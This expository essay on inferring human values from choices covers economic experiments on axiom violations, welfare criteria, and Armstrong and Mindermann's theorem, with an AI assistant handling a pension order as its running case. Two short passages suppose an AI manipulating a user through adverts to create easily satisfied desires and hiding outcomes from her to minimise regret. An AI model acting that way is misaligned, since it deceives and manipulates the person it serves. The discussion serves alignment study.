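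A person who keeps her Allais choices might reject the axiom, might not have understood it, or might not accept the table of tickets as a fair picture of what she was offered. Allais stated only probabilities, and Mongin complains that MacCrimmon changed the meaning of the axiom by adding particular events to produce them. Mongin also points out that the usual proof treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equivalent to a single simple lottery, which some people may be unable or unwilling to do. So keeping a choice doesn't prove that the person has considered the axiom and rejected it.

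### Letting people revise either the rule or the choice

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) removed the experimenter's arguments from the test. They asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and later showed them where they had broken those rules. Their main results come from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

The experiment had three stages:

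1. Subjects considered six axioms, including independence, which appeared on screen as simple diagrams with coloured circles for lotteries. For each axiom, they could let the rule make a choice for them or keep the choice for themselves. Real money depended on the answer.
2. Subjects chose between lotteries in 33 problems. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked the problems to produce as many violations as possible.
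3. Whenever someone had broken a rule that she had selected, she saw the rule and her choices side by side. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

Under one of the axioms, removing an option a person didn't choose should not change which of the others they pick. In an example from the third stage, a subject has chosen a 20% chance of $10 over both a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but picked the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery was removed. On the screen, the subject reads a neutrally worded explanation that following the rule would have led to a different choice.

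Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that people might select any rule an experimenter showed them, so they included the opposite of each axiom. One opposite was the rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer C to A. Subjects selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. But subjects who wanted to follow an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference small enough to be chance.

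This is what people did when they saw the conflicts, in percentages that do not always add up to 100 because of rounding:

| Rule that the choices broke | Conflicts | Left both alone | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
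| Opposites of the axioms, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts between the two and gave up the axiom in only 13%. These are shares of conflicts, not of people, and one person could have as many as 22 conflicts to review. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, people were more likely to give up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but they don't claim that violations are mistakes in general.

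The case that a choice is mistaken is strongest when it breaks one of the simplest rules. When people's choices conflicted with the rule that they should choose the same way when they face the same problem twice, they changed them to fit the rule 79% of the time. For the rule about removing an unwanted option, they did so 78% of the time. It is hard to think of a good reason to break either rule, and most people apparently had none.

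Independence, the axiom at stake in the Allais choices, did much worse. People changed their choices to fit it in only about a third of conflicts. In a shorter experiment that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran online with 500 people, subjects were as ready to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. This looks more like confusion, or a habit of going along with whatever is on the screen, than the correction of a mistake. Subjects could tell the rules apart to some extent, since only 25% had selected the opposite in the first place, against 75% for independence. But their revisions are poor evidence that anyone who breaks independence is making an error.

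The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their lottery choices and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into this correlation, but it does not suggest that careful thinkers side with Savage.

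It is also unclear why some people left both the rule and the choices alone. They may have tired as the experiment went on. Subjects left both alone in 31% of their first opportunities to revise a conflict with a given axiom and 40% of their last, though that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where people paid $1 to make a choice without the rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%. People may instead have seen no problem with keeping both. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention a suggestion by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that a person can reasonably hold on to both a general rule and a particular choice that breaks it.

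The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they drew their evidence from different groups. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied people who had endorsed a rule before they broke it. Allais would not have endorsed the independence axiom, so under their method he would have had no conflict to resolve. Slovic and Tversky presented the argument for the axiom to everyone who had broken it, whether or not they had sympathy for it.

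An assistant could use the same method on the pension order. The woman who has planned badly has told it that she means to live on the money from next spring. The assistant can show her that plan alongside the order and invite her to change either, or neither. If she cancels the order, the assistant has good evidence that the order was a mistake, without having decided for her which aim should take priority. Like any test of coherence, this method would not reveal the false belief in the guarantee, and it would reveal the wish to beat her brother only if she had already said that she does not want to invest out of envy.

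The averages are much less useful to the assistant than her own answer would be. The 47% figure does not imply that nearly half of all pension orders are mistaken, since Nielsen and Rehbeck chose their lotteries to elicit mistakes and the prizes were at most $30.

### Predictions about one's own feelings

People can also be wrong about how an outcome will feel. Under the full-information standard, that is a mistake even when all their preferences are consistent with one another. Psychologists look for it by asking people to predict how an event will affect them, then asking how they feel after it happens. People commonly overestimate how strongly and how long good and bad events will affect them, which the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call the impact bias.

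The size of the gap between how people predict they will feel and how they later say they feel depends on the event and on how researchers word the questions. The comparison is fair only if both questions are about the same feeling. If someone predicts how she will feel about losing money and is later asked how happy she is in general, her prediction may look wrong only because the questions were different.

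This kind of evidence could help with the case of the brother, since the woman may overestimate how long beating him would please her. Records of how long such victories please other people would be some evidence, but it would be better to know what she predicted before her own earlier victories and how she felt after them. A bad forecast would not by itself show that the order is a mistake, though, because she might want to beat her brother whether or not she enjoys it.

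### Ranking options by what a person never chooses

Letting people correct themselves works only if someone can ask them. Often there is only a record of what they chose, and their choices may differ from day to day. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a way to use such a record without first deciding what the person really wants.

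They describe every decision by a set of options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but should not count when someone else evaluates the options for them. Examples include the order in which a form lists the options, when the person decides and whether one option is preselected.

They then replace the usual idea of revealed preference with a stricter one. Roughly, x is unambiguously chosen over y (written x P\* y) if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, neither is ranked above the other.

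This ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it has no cycles, so nobody could use it to justify leading her from option to option and back to where she started. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any criterion that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice. When a person's choices satisfy the standard axioms, this ranking agrees with ordinary revealed preference.

An analyst has to decide which features of a choice belong to the options and which are ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if another person made the decision. A car's colour belongs to the options because the car will look the same to its owner whoever picks it, so a planner who has to give someone a red or a green car can sensibly ask which she would pick. A default on a form she fills in herself affects only her act of choosing, so it is an ancillary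 condition. Hunger belongs to the options because it changes what eating the food is like. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may classify features differently, and say that their method would then at least show where the disagreement lies.

### When a default changes the pension order

Suppose the woman gives her pension order by filling in an online form. It offers a spread of funds, the shares of the single company and a cash account that pays no interest. Now suppose we somehow know what she would do with three versions of the form:

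| Version of the form | What she chooses |
|---|---|
| Funds already ticked | Funds |
| Shares already ticked | Shares |
| Nothing ticked | Funds |

She never chooses the cash account when the funds or the shares are available, so she ranks both above cash. An assistant that moved her money into cash to protect her would be giving her the option she ranks last.

The test doesn't rank the funds against the shares. When both are available, she chooses the funds twice and the shares once, but one option ranks above another only if she *never* chooses the other when both are available. If the test counted versions of the form instead, anyone could change the result by inventing more versions with the shares already ticked.

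Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst remove some choices from the record, which they call pruning, before comparing the rest. If the assistant discards the form with the shares ticked, she never chooses the shares in the remaining forms when she could have the funds, so the funds rank as unambiguously better. If it discards the other two forms instead, the shares rank as better. In both cases the assistant has learned nothing new about her, and the ranking comes entirely from its decision about which forms to distrust.

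The assistant could decline to prune and accept that her choices do not rank the two. It would then have no basis in her choices for overriding an order to buy the shares. But if it designs the form, it cannot rule out influencing her decision, because she has to fill in some version of it, and even a version with nothing ticked has to list one option first.

### What makes a circumstance suspect

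Bernheim and Rangel give a harder example, in which a person chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Suppose that in January the woman would put her pension in funds, but in June, when she has the money, she wants the shares. Some people would trust her January choice, because she was too far from the decision for temptation to affect her, while others would trust her June choice, because in January she could not properly appreciate the excitement. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", and a general proof shows that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from her mistakes.

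So whoever declares a condition suspect needs some other reason. In the case of the form, the most convincing reason would be that she misunderstood what she was choosing. The assistant can check this without any theory about her deeper wishes by asking her what she has just bought. If she says "a spread of funds" when she has bought the shares, she did not choose the shares in any sense that deserves respect. This is the most modest version of the full-information standard, since the only fact she lacks is what the form says.

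She might also reject the influence herself. If the assistant shows her two versions of the form and points out that she answered them differently, she may say that a tick in a box should not decide how she lives at 70. This is close to what Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and it relies on coherence. But the comparison screen is a new condition that could also influence her. She may choose the funds there because she feels watched. Still, it gives her more information than either form alone, which is Nielsen and Rehbeck's reason for trusting revised choices over original ones.

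Other signs, such as how quickly she chose, are weaker. In the online experiment, the people who changed their lotteries to fit independence first clicked after 28 seconds, while those who dropped the axiom took 41 seconds. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had the stronger preference. The designer's motives are not a good guide either. If the company that issues the shares had ticked the box, she would have an excellent reason to distrust the company, but a well-meaning regulator's form with the funds ticked might push her just as hard.

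Bernheim and Rangel are cautious about pruning, which means deleting some of a person's choices from the data. They mention removing choices made in situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but they value their framework partly because it can handle conflicting choices. An analyst using it can therefore demand a good justification before deleting any of them.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside the person

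The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more general criticism in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that much work on correcting people's choices treats a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the agent has consistent preferences but the shell distorts them when the person chooses, so an economist who knows how the shell works can subtract the distortion and find out what the person really wants. They saw no good psychological reason to believe that such an agent exists.

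Their criticism is a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct the pension order by removing the effect of the default. Suppose the woman reads the form carefully, knows every relevant fact and reasons without error. She might still find whichever option is ticked more attractive, whether that is the shares or the funds. She may have no underlying ranking for the assistant to recover. If it says that she "really" prefers the funds, it has made up a preference and attributed it to her.

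Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) found Savage's reasoning sound in an important respect, but denied that it supports the idea that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract other people's errors, even though his change of mind might seem to show that people have consistent underlying preferences they can reach by thinking. They seem right, because Savage already accepted the principle he used to correct himself, while someone who applies it to a stranger is assuming that the stranger accepts it too. Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked their subjects whether they accepted such principles, which partly meets the objection, although many of those who accepted independence would not act on it when they had to choose.

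Bernheim had answered part of this criticism years before Infante and his colleagues published it. He rejected both inferring a person's well-being from her choices and measuring it directly. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, he recommended defining welfare in terms of choice itself, which avoids what he called "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about underlying objectives. In this view, an AI should respect the woman's choices because they are hers, whether or not they reveal anything else about her. The approach does not assume that there is a rational agent inside her. If she has no settled preference between funds and shares, it leaves the two unranked.

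This reply works as long as nobody discards any of her choices as mistaken. It still works when someone discards a choice because she misread the form, since that depends on what she believed she was buying and not on a hidden set of consistent preferences. It is much less convincing when someone discards a choice because she was tempted or envious. To discard the June order and keep the January one, the assistant has to decide that her judgment when calm overrides her judgment when she was tempted or envious, and nothing in the record of her choices supports that. Those who want an AI to make such corrections need to argue directly for giving her calm judgment that authority.

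### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a test that seems to avoid the problem. They recommend changing how options are presented, for instance by choosing a better default, while leaving people free to pick any of them. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so the woman herself would judge whether the funds or the shares were good for her.

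The test rules out some interference. If a woman understands her options, has always preferred shares and would be furious to find her money in funds, an assistant that moves it there doesn't pass the test just because financial advisers like funds. The test works well when people have a clear goal and a nudge helps them reach it. For example, a warning that shares carry no guarantee would help someone who wants a safe income.

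Thaler and Sunstein's standard, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", works badly when the woman's judgment depends on which default the assistant chose. If the default were funds, she would get used to them and be glad to have them, but she would also be glad to have the shares if they were the default, because she would come to enjoy following the price. Either default would therefore make her better off by her own later judgment. The standard doesn't specify which later judgment the assistant should use, and the assistant can't rely on her earlier one because she had no settled view before she saw the form.

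The timing of her judgment also matters. If she judges the purchase on the day, she has not yet experienced its consequences. The same is true of users who rate an AI's answers as soon as they read them. If she judges it a year later, she knows what happened to the share price, and that may sway her regardless of why she gave the order. To find out whether the order was a mistake when she gave it, the assistant would do better to tell her about the guarantee and then ask her before it buys anything, while neither of them knows how the price will change.

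## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Asking the woman what she believes about the shares works well, but an assistant cannot ask about everything, so it would help if it could learn her values by watching her. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to do this by observing what a person does and looking for the values that would explain it.

If people always chose what was best by their own values, watching them in enough situations would reveal those values. Because people make mistakes, an AI has to infer both what a person values and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both, however much of it the AI observes.

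### Policies, rewards and planners

The proof uses three terms:

- A policy, π, is a complete list of what a person would do in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it.
- A planner, p, is whatever turns her reward function into her policy. It includes her reasoning along with all her biases, false beliefs and lapses of attention.

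A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π. The assistant has to find the right compatible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the assistant's task as easy as they can by assuming it already knows the woman's whole policy. It knows what she would do with her pension today, after a night's sleep, or after her brother went bankrupt. Since it can predict her perfectly, watching her longer would teach it nothing.

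Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the two compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

So her behaviour does not rule out any values. She might love risk, crave safety or care only about the price of tin, and in each case some planner would lead her to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

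The ambiguity between values and mistakes can remain in every new situation an observer puts a person in, which makes it worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. For example, doubling every score in a reward function leaves a person's best choices unchanged, but this is harmless because her ranking of the options also stays the same. Two different sets of values also sometimes recommend the same choice, but an observer can separate them by putting the person in new situations.

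### Three readings of the pension order

Suppose the woman can put her pension only into the shares or into a spread of funds. Here are three pairs that lead to the same order:

| Reading | Value of shares | Value of funds | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational risk-lover | +1 | −1 | Picks what she values most | Shares |
| An overconfident person who wants security | −1 | +1 | Picks what would suit her best if the company could not fail | Shares |
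| Someone who always picks the worst | −1 | +1 | Picks what she values least | Shares |

If she loves risk and the assistant acts on either of the other readings, it buys the funds, and she gets −1 instead of +1. If she wants security and the assistant assumes she loves risk, it buys the shares, and she again gets −1. In both cases the assistant is trying to serve her but does the opposite of what she values.

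The assistant might test her by mentioning that companies like this one often fail. An overconfident person would probably withdraw the order, and a risk-lover would probably repeat it. But a risk-lover who panics at warnings would also withdraw it, and then the withdrawal would be her mistake. If she withdraws the order, the assistant can rule out that she is a calm risk-lover, but not that she values risk. Every observation eliminates some pairs but leaves others for every reward function.

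Nothing a person does can contradict the absurd idea that she always picks the option she likes least. We reject it because we already believe that people tend to choose what they like. An AI assistant would need to start with that belief too, since it could not learn it from her behaviour alone.

### How much harm a wrong reading could do

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an assistant that cannot identify a person's values has no cautious course of action that would be tolerable under every set of values the person might hold. They use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

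Everitt and colleagues studied AI systems that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any reading could be wrong, the reading for baking cakes might be false and the reading for the shower correct. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an irrational person's behaviour as a similarly unreliable signal of her values.

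Regret is the amount by which an AI falls short of the best it could have done. If V\* is the best total score available under a reward function R, and V is the total that the AI's policy π earns, then

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

The bound is that, whatever policy π the AI follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. By the first theorem, that reward function is compatible with everything the person has done.

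The proof compares each reward function R with its negative, −R. If the best possible total under R is M, the worst is m and the AI earns v, then its regret is M − v. Under −R, the best total is −m and the AI earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound.

For the pension, M is 1 and m is −1, so the worst possible regret is 2. An assistant that buys the shares has a regret of 0 if the woman loves risk and 2 if she wants security. If it buys the funds, those numbers swap. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, which is half of the worst. The bound also applies to an assistant that always carries out her orders, which has a regret of 2 if she always orders what she values least.

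The bound is for the worst case and covers every reward function, including implausible ones, so it does not show that a real assistant would probably do this badly. Everitt and colleagues call their own version unsurprising, because if errors can take any form, the signal has no connection with the truth. They take this as a reason to state precisely how the signal and the truth are related. For an assistant, that would mean stating how the woman's orders are related to her values.

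### Accuracy does not choose between the readings

Every compatible pair predicts the woman's behaviour perfectly, so we cannot choose between them by looking for the one that predicts best, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same observations.

Christiano had described the same difficulty in 2015 without the mathematics. He imagined an AI with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle to collecting and processing data, but he considered it wide open.

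Christiano added that standard machine learning methods cannot produce the missing account of mistakes, because they reward a model only for predicting accurately. He thought progress in cognitive science might give an answer, but was much more likely to show that the question was badly defined. If someone found a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he expected it to be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's values.

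People often defend their guesses about what others want by pointing to successful predictions, but a wrong guess can also predict correctly. If I assume that my neighbour wants a quiet life, I can predict that he will complain about the party. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes it from treating someone as having preferences in order to satisfy them. My neighbour's complaint confirms my prediction, but he might love noise and complain out of habit. I need to know which is true only if I am deciding whether to turn the music down for his sake.

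### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

When theories predict equally well, people generally prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. An assistant that followed this principle would discard the reading on which the woman always picks the worst option if that reading were more complicated than the sensible ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three compatible pairs that are extremely simple and completely useless. They call these pairs degenerate:

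| What she values | How she chooses | What an AI serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every action scores 0 | Follows her policy whatever she values | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Doing whatever her policy lists, which scores 1 while anything else scores 0 | Picks the action with the highest immediate score | Keep her behaving exactly as she does |
| Avoiding whatever her policy lists, which scores −1 while anything else scores 0 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate score | Stop her doing whatever she would have done |

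Adding a few lines to a program for the woman's policy turns it into one of these degenerate pairs, so the pairs are only slightly more complicated than the policy. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, and this also takes very little code. The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be.

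Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible reading from its opposite. For any pair of reward function and planner compatible with the behaviour, there is another in which every score in the reward function is reversed and the planner begins by reversing the scores it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. If the original pair described an overconfident woman who wants security, the new one describes a woman who dreads security and pursues it by mistake whenever she isn't being overconfident. A program that picks the smallest number is no longer than one that picks the largest, so Occam's razor gives little reason to prefer either pair.

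These results depend on the computer language, because a short program in one language can be long in another. Someone could invent a language that describes the correct pair with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps like reversing a score take only a little code, but they admit nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time does not rule out the pair in which she values nothing or, with one further assumption, the other two. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because each degenerate pair has a very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which she values nothing on some occasions and values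 doing whatever she does on the rest.

### What is proved and what is only argued

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function is compatible with the woman's behaviour. They also proved that, given a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible and reversing a pair adds little complexity. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complicated than these, and they give three kinds of evidence for it.

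Human error is complex. In one experiment, people offered different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable planner would have to include not just the existence of anchoring but also specify how strong it is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

People also disagree about what is rational. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and Slovic and Tversky's subjects disagreed about Allais's lotteries. The order of survey questions can change how someone assesses her own values. People have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, though Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this does not prove that none exists.

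The argument from detail is weak. It shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the woman's behaviour is complicated too, and the argument depends on how much more complicated the pair is than the behaviour. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour represents her goals and her flawed attempts to reach them. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and Occam's razor might narrowly favour it.

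The argument from disagreement is better. If two careful people know everything the woman would do and still disagree about which of her choices are mistakes, describing either verdict requires some information about the person who gave it. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the theorem in similar terms, saying that a planner and a reward function together contain strictly more information than the policy they produce. The theorem doesn't establish how much more, since a single extra fact, such as which of two opposite readings is correct, would satisfy it.

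The same paper assumes that someone who knew both the woman's planner and her policy could work out her reward function. This seems right as long as her choices depend at all on her values. A theory of errors would therefore be very useful to an assistant, which could infer her values from that theory and her behaviour together but not from either alone.

### People judge each other's mistakes all the time

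People judge whether others have made mistakes, which the theorem seems to rule out. A friend who heard about the pension order would soon have an opinion about whether it was a mistake, and other friends would often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by saying that the theorem applies to people too. If people reach similar conclusions that behaviour alone does not determine, they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

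We rarely notice ourselves judging whether someone is being irrational. Like catching a ball, it feels easy but is hard to write down as a set of instructions.

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong looks for some of these assumptions. He prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody calls that inconsistent. People call a change of preference irrational when they think its cause should not matter, so much of our idea of rationality is a theory about what should not affect our preferences.

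Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer less for a product after hearing a low random number. In the second, the seller either insults or compliments them, and Armstrong expects them to offer less after an insult. The third is the same as the second, except that people know everything will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the broadcast insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. The behaviour is much the same each time, but we judge it differently because we think people care about insults and reputations and don't care about random numbers.

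A reader of the post applied this to people who pay for a series of swaps that leaves them where they started, like the traveller who keeps swapping her ticket. She looks irrational because we assume that she only wants to be in a city she likes. If she enjoys swapping tickets, she is paying for something she enjoys. To call her mistaken, we need a view about what people care about.

The same applies to the wish to beat a brother. Two people who had watched the woman for her whole life could still disagree about her order. One who thinks rivalry is a normal part of caring about family will see it as an expensive way of getting something she wants, while one who thinks envy is a passing disturbance will see it as a mistake.

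### Asking her, or looking inside her head

People also talk about their values. The woman might say, "I only bought the shares because I was angry with him." In practice, a remark like this is usually better evidence than her purchases. But speaking is also behaviour, so her remarks are already part of her policy. One possible planner makes her say she was angry whatever she felt, just as another makes her buy shares whatever she wants. An assistant that believes the remark assumes that her statements about herself are usually true.

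That assumption is reasonable but needs exceptions, because people lie, flatter themselves and misremember. An assistant could learn the exceptions from statements that somebody has labelled true or false. Armstrong objects that the labels are also human statements. If the woman labels her own remarks, she may mislead the assistant again, and if strangers label them, the assistant is using their biases to judge hers.

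Regret has the same problem. "Why didn't I stop to think?" suggests a mistake more strongly than "I wish the price hadn't fallen," because the speaker is criticising the choice rather than the luck. Another of the *Normative assumptions* posts considers the rule that stated regret is often correct. The rule helps somewhat when combined with a preference for simple explanations. However, it needs a complicated account of when regret is reliable, and an AI that relied on the rule alone might try to minimise regret, for example by keeping her from finding out how the funds performed.

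Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting as though he has it. Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and trust his confidence. These motives are opposites here, but they lead to the same action. Observers might do better by examining how she reaches her decision. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

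Reading the code works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance. Brains have no labels, so a scientist with a perfect model of the woman's brain would still need a rule for deciding which parts were her beliefs, her values and her biases. The model might make a good rule easier to find, because it would show which of her choices depend on the same process.

People may also have no reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people approximately maximise anything, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It stresses that people have limited time to think, hold values that they cannot measure on one scale, and partly construct their preferences as they go. This makes the search for the correct pair look misguided, as the economists who criticised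 the idea of an inner rational agent would expect. But the assistant still has to decide which of the woman's orders to question, and it still can't tell which from her behaviour.

The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows someone a manipulative advertisement, sees her buy the product and concludes that she likes it. Perhaps she rationally wants the product after seeing the advertisement, or perhaps her values never changed and the advertisement made her act against them. Her behaviour is compatible with both readings. A system rewarded for satisfying her has an incentive to create desires that are easy to satisfy, unless its designers have told it to prefer the second reading.

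### Whether language models supply the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote before developers had trained large language models on enormous amounts of human text. In much of that text, including novels, advice columns and court reports, people judge choices. A language model can therefore predict that most people would call the pension order a mistake if the woman believed in a guarantee that didn't exist, but not if she knew the odds and liked them.

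The theorem still holds. The model has learned what people call a mistake, and a designer who treats its predictions as the truth about the woman is making a normative assumption. But the designer can state this assumption in one sentence, which is much less work than specifying particular biases in advance. That makes the theorem a smaller practical obstacle than it seemed in 2017.

Armstrong considered a similar procedure, which collects many human statements about values, along with statements about which of them to trust, and applies machine learning to them all. He thought it was "not completely useless" as a definition of human values, but expected it to fail hideously in unusual cases. He preferred to start by choosing the emotions and the stories about ourselves that we care about, and to train an AI to recognise those before it interprets anyone's answers.

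Human judgements of error can also be wrong, and a model may copy those mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of models including GPT-4o with a large set of real human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. Their predictions were closer to the choices of someone who multiplies each payoff by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The models' inferences from other people's choices also correlated highly with those of human judges, who tend to assume that others are rational. An assistant with this habit would too readily infer that the woman had good reasons for her order.

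Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. The experiments tested the models' own answers, not their judgements of other people. Still, the results suggest that a model relying on borrowed judgement could correct the woman's beliefs about the company more confidently than her attitude to risk, where a human-like answer may reproduce either a common taste or a common mistake.

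A model may know what people value in general without being able to identify what one person values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tested this with choices that fitted two explanations equally well. For example, an invented user might always prefer an option that avoided harm and used formal language over one that was fair and used informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an option that avoided harm but used informal language or one that was fair but used formal language. Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

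The user's record fit both explanations perfectly, so the models could not have inferred the answer from it alone. To choose between them, Ashkinaze and colleagues assumed that people care more about harm than about formal language. This is sensible, and their human raters did tend to see the values as deeper than the surface features. But they accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, since values do not always guide choices. Human participants predicted users' choices with 91% success, but they had been told what the user valued, so the study does not show that people would be better than the models at working it out. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The result does show that a model can have the information that harm matters more than tone and still not use it when interpreting a person's choices.

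It also matters whose judgements a model has learned. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared language models with human data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and found that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values. If that carries over to judgements of error, an assistant would give one verdict on the brother's case where people would give several, and the woman couldn't know that others disagreed with it. A designer could instead ask the model to estimate how people would divide. Nearly everyone would agree that the imaginary guarantee makes the order a mistake. If half of them thought envy also made it a mistake, the assistant could report that split, which would be more honest than a single verdict, but it would still need a rule for what to do when people are split.

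## Learning a model of human error from data

An assistant cannot identify someone's mistakes from their behaviour alone, but it can learn a good deal from that behaviour once a designer has specified what kinds of mistake to expect. Most designers assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones and err at random. Researchers have studied what an AI gains from a more realistic assumption and how badly a wrong one misleads it.

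### Alice and the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe Alice, who walks most of the way to a vegetarian café, then turns into a doughnut shop and eats there, although the same chain has a branch nearer her starting point. Her walk makes little sense whichever food she prefers, since she could have gone to the nearer branch for a doughnut or kept walking to the café.

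Evans and colleagues explain the walk by present bias. Many people would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. A common formula for this, called hyperbolic discounting, values a reward u after a delay d at

u / (1 + kd)

where k measures the strength of the bias. Suppose that k is 1, that a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice and the vegetarian meal 10, and that the doughnut shop is four minutes from her home and the café six.

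| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 6 / (1 + 4) = 1.2 | 10 / (1 + 6) = 1.4 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 6 / (1 + 0) = 6 | 10 / (1 + 2) = 3.3 |

One woman sets out for a café but gives in to temptation at the door of a shop on the way. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she does not foresee this. Beth has similar tastes, but they call her sophisticated because she knows she would give in and takes a longer road to avoid the shop.

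### The same meals under two assumptions

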